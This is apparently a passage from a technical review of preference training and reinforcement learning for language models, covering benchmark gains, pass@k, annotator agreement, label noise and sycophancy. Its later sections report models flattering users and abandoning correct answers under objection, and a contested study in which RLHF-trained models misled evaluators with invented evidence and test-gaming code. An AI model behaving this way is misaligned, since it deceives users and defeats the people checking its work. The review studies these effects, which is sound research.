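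| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 78.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| DROP | 61.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 77.2 | 74.1 | 74.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 81.4 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 88.0 |
| Safety average | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

DPO produced most of the mathematics gains. In the 8B model, it accounted for 8.1 of the 11.4 points gained on GSM8K after SFT and 10.5 of the 12.2 gained on MATH. In the 70B model, it accounted for the whole gain on GSM8K. The 405B model's MATH score, however, fell during DPO and rose during RLVR.

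RLVR started from a model that DPO had already improved, and the 70B model had little room left to improve on GSM8K, so these figures do not show that RLVR is the weaker method. The gains from DPO are not evidence about human feedback, because the preference data was synthetic. The DPO training was also partly aimed at the skill being tested, since about 35,000 of the roughly 425,000 prompts that Lambert and colleagues selected for it came from two mathematics collections.

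Training also lowered some scores. RLVR reduced the 8B model's safety average from 87.2 to 85.5, a smaller drop than the 5.9 points it had already lost during DPO. DPO also reduced the 8B model's programming score and the 70B model's score on DROP. The alignment tax therefore persisted after InstructGPT, although in Tülu 3 most capability scores rose and the others fell by a few points at most.

### How preferences can improve mathematics

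A preference reward can help even when nobody checks the final answer. If judges favor solutions that show their working, the model learns to write out more steps, and it can then use the result of each step in the next. A good reward model can also detect some errors. If it penalizes rambling, the trained model is more likely to reach an answer before it hits its output limit.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, provide the clearest evidence for the last of these effects. At Nvidia, they trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000 preference pairs, more than half of them from public annotated datasets and the rest made with language models. They then applied RLHF directly after SFT, using no mathematics or programming prompts. The changes from the SFT baseline, in points, were:

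| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | IFEval (precise instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, reasoning only | +2.6 | +3.5 | +10.6 | −20.8 |
| 8B, reasoning and direct answers | +2.5 | +2.2 | +10.5 | −20.7 |
| 14B, reasoning only | +1.5 | +0.7 | +9.2 | −12.4 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to less repetition and verbosity. During training, the reward model usually scored only the final answer. If the reasoning never ended, the reward model scored the unfinished text, which tended to earn a low reward. The models therefore learned to finish within the 12,000 tokens allowed. Since the prompts contained no mathematics, this explanation is more plausible than the models having learned new methods.

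The large losses on IFEval are another alignment tax. Wang and colleagues suggest that the qualities people prefer can conflict with strict rules about an answer. Later training with automatic checks on whether the model followed instructions more than reversed the loss. RLHF also produced only part of the final gain in mathematics. On AIME 2025, the 8B model that can also answer directly scored 72.8 after SFT, 75.0 after RLHF and 80.1 after all its reinforcement learning, which included a stage of RLVR on mathematics.

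A model's score can change greatly depending on whether it gives an answer at all. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares checkpoints of one model before and after reinforcement learning, and reports a rise from 48.7 to 84.8 on MATH but only from 72.9 to 74.4 on AIME 2025. AIME problems are much harder than most of those in MATH, so a model that solved 73% of them is very unlikely to have failed half of MATH for lack of mathematical ability. Part of the MATH gain came because, after reinforcement learning, more responses still contained an answer once the grader had removed the reasoning.

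### Why preferences often fail to help

The same reward model that improved Nvidia's models worked poorly for training on mathematics. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, it picked the better answer in 98.4% of reasoning pairs. Yet in an early experiment, leaving mathematics prompts in the RLHF data lowered performance on AIME 2025 by 2%. As with Rufus-Air, a reward model that tells good stored answers from bad ones can still misjudge the new answers a model writes during training. Reinforcement learning then leads the model to produce more wrong solutions that look right.

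Giving the reward model information about correctness helps, but only up to a point. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models on both preferences and labels that marked solutions as right or wrong, which makes their method a mixture of RLHF and training for correctness. They applied PPO and GRPO to a 9-billion-parameter SFT model in eight main runs:

| Test | SFT baseline | Range after reinforcement learning |
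|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.2 | 51.4 to 53.5 |
| GSM8K | 85.3 | 85.0 to 87.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.8 | 30.1 to 33.9 |
| MMLU | 71.4 | 69.4 to 72.2 |

All four PPO runs lowered MMLU scores slightly. On MATH, most of the improvement came early in training, and accuracy then barely changed while the reward kept rising. Larger models also gained less. With the same 32B reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for the 9B model to 1.9 for one of about 200B. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model limit the gains from further training.

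RLHF left Rufus-Air's AIME scores almost unchanged, and Chang and colleagues attribute the progress in competition mathematics to a separate stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning. Preference training seems to help most when a model has the knowledge to solve a problem but does not show its working or finish its answer, and less when SFT has already taught it to reason at length and answer in the right form.

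### One attempt or many

Most benchmarks report pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, then over $N$ problems

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1-(1-p_i)^k\Big)$$

Suppose a test has two problems, which a model solves with probabilities of 50% and 2%. Its pass@1 is 26%. Reinforcement learning then raises the first probability to 90% and lowers the second to 0%, so pass@1 rises to 45%. However, the original model scores higher than the trained one from four attempts onward. With 256 attempts, it almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

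Pass@1 is the relevant measure for a user who wants one answer. Pass@k with a large $k$ comes closer to measuring what a model can do at all, but only if someone can recognize the correct attempt. Lucky guesses can also raise pass@k, especially when the answer is a small whole number.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to challenge the belief that RLVR teaches models to reason in new ways. On six mathematics benchmarks, they compared pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR. The RLVR models solved more problems at small $k$, but the pretrained models overtook them as $k$ grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the pretrained 32B model solved about 9% more problems than its RLVR version with 128 attempts.

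To check whether lucky guesses explained this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The pretrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. The pretrained models could also already produce the RLVR models' solutions, though less often. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and can narrow the range of problems it solves.

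Their result fits the formula for the ideal RLHF model, which multiplies the starting model's probabilities and so keeps very rare answers rare. Training has a further limitation. GRPO, which many of these studies use, compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If only one of eight attempts is correct, the correct attempt's $A_i$ is about 2.6 and training makes it more likely, while each wrong attempt gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, all eight fail 85% of the time, and updates from other problems can make the rare correct solution even less likely.

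### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

In mathematics, Yue and colleagues started from pretrained models, so their comparison skips SFT. They also found that distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's reasoning, does widen the range of problems it can solve. Much current SFT is distillation. For example, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the SFT stage of Olmo 3 Think used about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two other models. New abilities may therefore enter a model during SFT, with later stages making them more reliable.

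Several studies from 2026 support this division of labor, although some of the differences are small:

- *Beyond Compression* (2026) found that on a set of hard problems, an SFT model solved 45% within 224 attempts and the model after GRPO solved 37%.
- *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) started from a small instruction-tuned Qwen model and found no significant change in how many hard problems it could solve after GRPO. Fine-tuning the model on its own shortest correct solutions made this measure significantly worse.
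- *What Broke & Why* describes a run on Qwen3-14B that raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Those figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the loss may be a single problem.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internal representations of arithmetic errors. RLVR improved behavior by changing which outputs the models produced, without altering those representations.

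The main objection is that an overall pass@k score can hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. RLVR made some of them solvable, including on a benchmark outside the training data, but as training continued, the model became unable to solve a growing number of other problems. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) counted both gains and losses and found that a model trained with ordinary GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems the starting model could solve and newly solved 5.4%.

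Chance could account for part of these gains and losses. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. If the starting model were run twice, with 256 attempts each time, there is a 35% chance that exactly one run would solve the problem. The starting model would therefore have solved some of the "newly solved" problems in another 256 attempts, and failed some of the "lost" ones. Sampling it twice would show how many problems change status without any training.

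Another experiment in the same study of overtraining gives stronger evidence of new ability. The researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, and its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's. An overall rise is harder to explain by chance turnover, because chance should produce losses as well as gains.

The choice of training problems therefore seems to affect the answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that RLVR is safest when correct solutions are already fairly common, and proposes keeping the starting model's behavior on problems it solves only rarely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead for working up from easier problems, which can bring harder ones within reach so that the model sometimes solves them and can learn from its successes.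 Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods of the time and suggested that longer training, better exploration and multi-turn interaction might do more.

Almost all of this evidence concerns RLVR. For preference training, *Sequent-Prover* (2026) directly compares SFT and DPO on formal reasoning problems that a program can check. The 4-billion-parameter SFT and DPO models solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO model alone solved another 25, and the SFT model alone another 8. DPO alone solved 13 problems and SFT alone 8 at 9B, compared with 7 and 0 at 27B, so DPO added very few problems at any of these sizes.

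DPO improved reliability more. In the 27B model, it raised the rate of verified correct answers by 4.6 points and the share of problems solved in all four attempts (pass^4) by 1.2 points. Pass^4 can be much lower than pass@4, the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts. On a separate set of 180 problems, a trained 4B model scored 94.8% on pass@4 but only 74.3% on pass^4.

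## How far human annotators agree, and where they err together

Reward models and human win rates both depend on people's choices between answers, and two people who compare the same answers often choose differently. In the best-known RLHF studies, annotators agreed on 63% to 77% of pairs. Collecting more labels averages out independent mistakes, but it does not correct mistakes that most annotators share, such as preferring an answer that flatters the user or argues well for a false claim.

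### Agreement rates and chance

The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same answer. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so researchers often correct for chance, most commonly with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected if both annotators labelled at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. When two answers appear in random order, $p_e$ is about 50%, so an agreement rate of 72.6% gives a kappa of 0.45.

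Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement in both of their groups of InstructGPT labellers. For comparison, they quote a rate from an earlier OpenAI project, in which researchers compared text summaries. Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with those of Anthropic's crowdworkers, and *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, gives separate rates for helpfulness and harmlessness. The kappas below assume a 50% chance level:

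| Annotators | Task | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training labellers | Answers to customers' prompts | 72.6% (±1.5) | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT's held-out labellers | Answers to customers' prompts | 77.3% (±1.3) | 0.55 |
| OpenAI researchers | Summaries | 73% (±4) | 0.46 |
| Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers | Replies in conversations | About 63% | 0.26 |
| Students (*RMB*) | Helpfulness | 70% | 0.40 |
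| Students (*RMB*) | Harmlessness | 86% | 0.72 |

Differences in conditions affect these rates. The *RMB* students first read a list of key features for each prompt, which probably made their choices more alike. OpenAI screened its training labellers for sensitivity to harmful content and to the preferences of different groups, but the unscreened held-out labellers agreed more often. Higher agreement doesn't prove that the labels are better, because labellers can also agree by using the same shortcuts.

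Anthropic chose its workers for the quality of their writing rather than their agreement with anyone. The 63% agreement rate comes from about 320 examples. Bai and colleagues suspect that this sample was unrepresentative, because their reward models also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. But the researchers had already dropped every comparison where the worker expressed only the weakest preference, which should have raised agreement.

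Some recent studies allow more than two options, so their raw agreement rates are not comparable with those in the table. In *SHARD* (2026), three crowdworkers judged the helpfulness of each of 50 pairs and could declare a tie. At least two of the three agreed on 49 pairs, but random choices among the three options would produce such a majority about 78% of the time, and their kappa was a moderate 0.48. In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, two annotators agreed on 78.3% of 23 pairs, with a kappa of 0.658. The same raw rate on a two-way choice would give a kappa of only 0.57.

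Agreement on numerical ratings can be lower still. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers rated 900 assistant responses. Agreement was measured with alpha, which corrects for chance. A typical worker scored 0.32 against the average of the others, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.58 against the human average.

Published agreement rates for recent training data are scarce. Lambert names Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, including HelpSteer3, as the largest recent releases of human preference data. As of 2026, however, no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

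### From agreement to an error rate

A simple model turns an agreement rate into an error rate. Suppose every pair has a correct choice and each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability $e$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's training labellers implies that each of them erred on about 16% of pairs. The same calculation gives an error rate of 13% for the held-out labellers and about 25% for Anthropic's 63% agreement.

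If the model is right, extra labels help a lot. When each annotator errs 16% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 7% of the time and the majority of five 3%. With an error rate of 25%, those figures rise to 16% and 10%. This averaging may explain why Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on many workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did.

The 25% estimate is based on the assumption that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers make errors equally often. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers would have to be wrong on 37% of pairs to produce the same agreement rate.

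The model also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that 45% of pairs are obvious and the other 55% are toss-ups. Agreement is again about 73%, but annotators now miss the supposedly correct choice 27% of the time. Extra labels would not help with the toss-ups, where the two answers may be equally good.

A larger problem is that people can differ without either being wrong. If 84% of people prefer a short answer and 16% prefer a detailed one, two people chosen at random agree 73% of the time. Two annotators who each make independent errors 16% of the time would agree just as often, so the agreement rate alone cannot distinguish differences in preference from mistakes. The rate would also be the same if annotators were wrong 84% of the time, so it does not show whether the majority is correct.

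### Labels without a preference behind them

Asking the same person twice can separate some of these cases, because someone with a stable minority taste should repeat their answer, while someone guessing often won't. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to argue that many labels record no real preference. It draws on decades of survey research, including the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers.

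Ghafouri and colleagues use the term "non-attitude" for a response from someone who has no opinion but answers because the task requires it. They distinguish this from a preference that someone constructs on the spot, which depends on what stands out at the time. An annotator can also misread the task. They consider only a stable preference to be a fully reliable training signal.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, a person's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). In PluriHarms, whose annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, the scores differed by that much in 240 of 673 pairs (36%). Some of the PluriHarms prompts differed in meaning, which could justify different scores. In a stricter check limited to prompts the researchers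 judged equivalent, 16.7% of repeated ratings differed by more than 30 points.

One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of 44 large discrepancies between ratings of identical material (57%) as non-attitudes. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% is not an estimate of the share of all labels that are meaningless.

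When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent PluriHarms annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators with below-average consistency also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the rest. The researchers conclude that the inconsistency is a bias toward leniency, not random noise that averages out.

The flipped verdicts may have another explanation. Someone who scores almost every prompt near 100 will look very consistent because the scores have little room to differ, so removing inconsistent annotators may have removed people who were sincerely more lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. Their evidence also comes from ratings, and an annotator who uses a 100-point scale erratically may still reliably choose the better of two answers. They accept that preferences are probably stable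 when the answers being compared clearly differ in quality.

Other researchers warn against treating disagreement as a defect to remove. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that disagreement can come from ambiguous wording or different values, and that how developers combine labels determines which views the model can learn from. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that experts also disagreed when they judged the safety of AI responses about mental health, and attributes this to different professional frameworks and norms. A majority vote among these experts would hide their disagreement about what good care is.

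The two positions are largely compatible. Ghafouri and colleagues also want to keep stable differences in values, and they object only to treating every label as if it recorded one. The hard cases arise when each annotator consistently applies a different meaning of a word. One may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, and repeating the question will not reveal this. Better instructions sometimes help. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a safety dataset, reports that researchers and annotators disagreed about whether a harmless answer also had to be correct. After the team revised its criteria, agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%.

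### A shared preference for agreement

Majority voting increases the error rate when most annotators make the same mistake. If a persuasive false answer fools 60% of people, a single label is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of five is wrong 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. If it fools 90% of people, two annotators will agree 82% of the time, so the labels would look reliable even though most of them are wrong.

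Annotators share some errors because they have limited time to check replies. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, could have a similar source. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether human labels reward it. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, then fitted a regression to predict which answer the worker had chosen. With the other features held equal, matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the strongest predictors. The effect was modest, since no feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Workers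 also favored truthful answers.

Anthropic's workers judged replies to their own messages, so any flattery was aimed at them. Sharma and colleagues tested whether people judge better when the reply is addressed to someone else. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and five crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, chose between a convincing answer that agreed with the misconception and one that explained the error. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. For the hardest ones, the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

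Agreement is often the right response, however, and a dataset can reward it for good reasons. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a model judge to assess whether the user's claim was valid as well as how far each answer agreed with it. At Meta, they analyzed comparisons from three human datasets:

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
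|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

When answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, it was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. But for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. Annotators evidently do not all reward flattery equally. This may depend on who they are and what they are asked to do, although the datasets also contain different prompts and answers.

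These gaps are unadjusted, so the more agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways. Sharma and colleagues' regression adjusts for some of these other qualities, but not for whether agreement was warranted. Together, the two studies provide evidence that human annotators modestly prefer agreement, which is harmful only in some contexts.

Replacing people with a model judge does not necessarily remove this preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using a judge instructed to emphasize values such as empathy and social harmony. The trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than versions whose judge was told to play those values down.

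### How much flattery comes from preference training

Even if labels reward agreement, a model may have learned to flatter before it reaches preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each training stage. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses after SFT and then after preference training:

| Behavior | SmolLM3 3B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
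|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Adopts the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy rate in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in another four. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. This is good evidence against blaming preference training in general but weak evidence about human labels, because the preference data for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 came mostly or entirely from AI models.

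*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from five families and likewise found that every model trained beyond pretraining sometimes gave up a stated answer when the user objected. But it found this behavior largely absent in pretrained models, whereas Yang and colleagues measured it there at 59% to 78%, higher than after SFT. Pretrained models are bad at holding a conversation, so the result may depend on how researchers format the prompts and which incoherent answers they discard.

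Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence from Claude 2, which was trained partly on human labels. During reinforcement learning, the model increasingly adjusted its feedback to match what users said they liked and repeated users' mistakes without correcting them. It was already sycophantic before this stage, which again suggests that earlier training was part of the cause.

### Evaluators misled after RLHF

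Besides telling people what they want to hear, a model could learn to make its wrong answers harder to detect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, a coding model of similar size wrote programs.

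Both models went through SFT and then PPO. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on human judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after PPO without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, measured on questions that both versions of the model got wrong:

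| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, which is worse than chance. They had not become careless, since readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programming students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for false answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder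 to read but passed the tests evaluators tended to write.

Ordinary RLHF may not have this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll review the code and attribute much of the result to major bugs. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500, so the model usually could not have known the right answer. The reward models did not receive the passages, so they could judge only how convincing an argument sounded.

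Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched to a model that could handle them and had it reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming task, where the code had truncated about 30% of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues replied that such truncation is common in practice, and that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate human judges with no time to read a long source.

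The human measurements still hold despite the critique. Evaluators who had the passage accepted many more of the false arguments that this training produced. It remains unproven that a model will learn to write such arguments when it has enough information to answer correctly and the reward model has enough to detect wrong answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of flattery in a released product came from users' feedback rather than from paid annotators. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

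In a post on May 2, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and the company did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly criticizes the wider research as mostly observational and often unable to show whether the reward signal, the training algorithm or both are responsible for sycophancy. The explanation is still plausible, because the person who gives a thumbs-up is the one the answer flatters, and the rating records how that person felt about one answer without comparing it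 with a more candid one.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users both gave good results. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the positive results from users. A larger trial would not have helped, since it would only have measured more precisely how much users liked being flattered.

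## What flawed preference labels do to the trained model

Random mistakes in preference labels mostly weaken the training signal, so a model trained on moderately noisy labels still improves. A preference that many annotators share can affect the model more, for better or worse, because the model learns it. In the best controlled comparison of preference data, researchers trained the same SFT model on fourteen datasets, and the resulting safety scores ranged from 58 to 93.

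### How label errors shrink the reward

Suppose a share $p$ of careful judgements would favor answer A over answer B, and annotators record the opposite choice in a random fraction $e$ of cases. The share of labels that favor A is then

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With an error rate of 25%, a true preference of 73% appears in the labels as 61.5%. A reward model fitted to those labels learns a gap of 0.47 between the two answers, compared with 1 for careful labels. A still scores higher than B, because random flips shrink the gaps between rewards without changing their order as long as the error rate is below 50%.

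In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, halving every reward gap has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so a developer could compensate by lowering the KL penalty. The larger cost is uncertainty about which answer is better. Flips bring the split $1-2e$ times as close to even, while sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels. For near-even pairs, the number of labels needed therefore grows by a factor of about

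$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2} = \frac{1}{2a-1}$$

where $a$ is the agreement rate between two annotators who err independently. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers, which implies an error rate of about 16%, raises the number of labels needed 2.2 times. Anthropic's 63% agreement, or about 25% errors, raises it 3.8 times.

If 60% of careful judges prefer response A to response B, about 100 labels are enough to put the result two standard errors away from a tie. If errors flip 25% of the labels, the expected split narrows to 55 to 45, and the same confidence takes about 400 labels. A reward model pools evidence from many similar pairs, so it doesn't need 400 labels for each pair, but the total amount of data it needs rises in the same way.

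Extra data does not correct a bias that most annotators share. It makes the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking, and a lower KL penalty then lets the language model move further toward the worse answer.

### How much a reward model's accuracy reveals

InstructGPT's reward models predicted new labellers' choices nearly as accurately (69.6%) as those of the labellers they were trained on (72.4%). They had therefore mostly learned preferences the two groups shared, which could include shared mistakes.

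Whether 72.4% is a good score for InstructGPT's reward model depends on why the labellers disagreed, and the score is consistent with two explanations. If each labeller made random errors on 16% of pairs, a perfect reward model would match 84% of their choices, and InstructGPT's would be wrong on about 17% of pairs. But if 45% of pairs were obvious and the rest were toss-ups, no model could match more than 72.5%, and InstructGPT's would be almost perfect.

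Accuracy can also stay nearly constant while label quality gets much worse. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed a random share of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on them, and tested both on 8,552 unaltered pairs. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, and with 30% reversed it was still above 61%. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. The smaller model's gap halved when 16% of labels were reversed, and the larger model's halved at 33%. The formula's prediction for near-even pairs, about 25%, lies between the two.

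To see how this affects a model's answers, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the best from increasingly large samples. Wu then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. Choosing from more answers helped less as more labels were reversed, and it didn't help at all when 50% were reversed. But the scores from every corrupted reward model kept rising with the number of answers, so a developer who monitored only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

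The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the smaller reward model disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% when a random 30% were reversed. This is worrying because annotators make most of their mistakes on close pairs. However, Wu reversed every pair in the group, whereas annotators who were guessing would get about half of them right and do less damage.

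*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found that reward models tolerate a lot of random noise. With a quarter of the training labels replaced by random ones, the score on RewardBench was 0.804, close to the result without added noise. It was 0.757 with half replaced and 0.532, roughly the level of guessing, with all replaced. The percentages of labels replaced are not comparable with Wu's, because a random choice between two answers is right about half the time. Replacing half the labels therefore makes only about a quarter of them wrong.

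### Adding errors to the training data

Language models trained on noisy labels also keep much of their improvement. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) includes the SFT baseline, which most such experiments omit. On a set of planning tasks, the SFT model won 47.7% of comparisons with answers from Google's PaLM 2-L. After DPO, the win rate was 83.0% with 10% of labels flipped, 81.5% with 20% and 79.6% with 30%. Raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 30% reduced the gain over SFT by only about a tenth.

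*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) repeated each DPO run with ten random seeds. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) instead measured how often the trained model's implied reward ranked the preferred answer higher. It also tested flips that depended on the lengths of the answers:

| DPO experiment | No added flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
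| Win rate, Anthropic data (*On Symmetric Losses*) | 84.5 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Win rate, UltraFeedback data (*On Symmetric Losses*) | 60.3 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| Accuracy, random flips (*Learning Where It Matters*) | 63.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| Accuracy, length-dependent flips (*Learning Where It Matters*) | 63.3 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports a similar fall in accuracy, from 63.6% to 55.2%, when 40% of labels were randomly flipped. The losses can be larger, as in *ROPO* (2024), where flipping 20% of labels lowered DPO's win rate by as much as 14.4%.

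The damage accelerates as the error rate approaches 50%. According to *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise and did harm at 50%. This roughly matches the label formula, which predicts that training needs 6 times as many labels at 30% errors as it would with no errors, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%. As errors increase, a dataset of fixed size is therefore large enough at first but quickly becomes too small.

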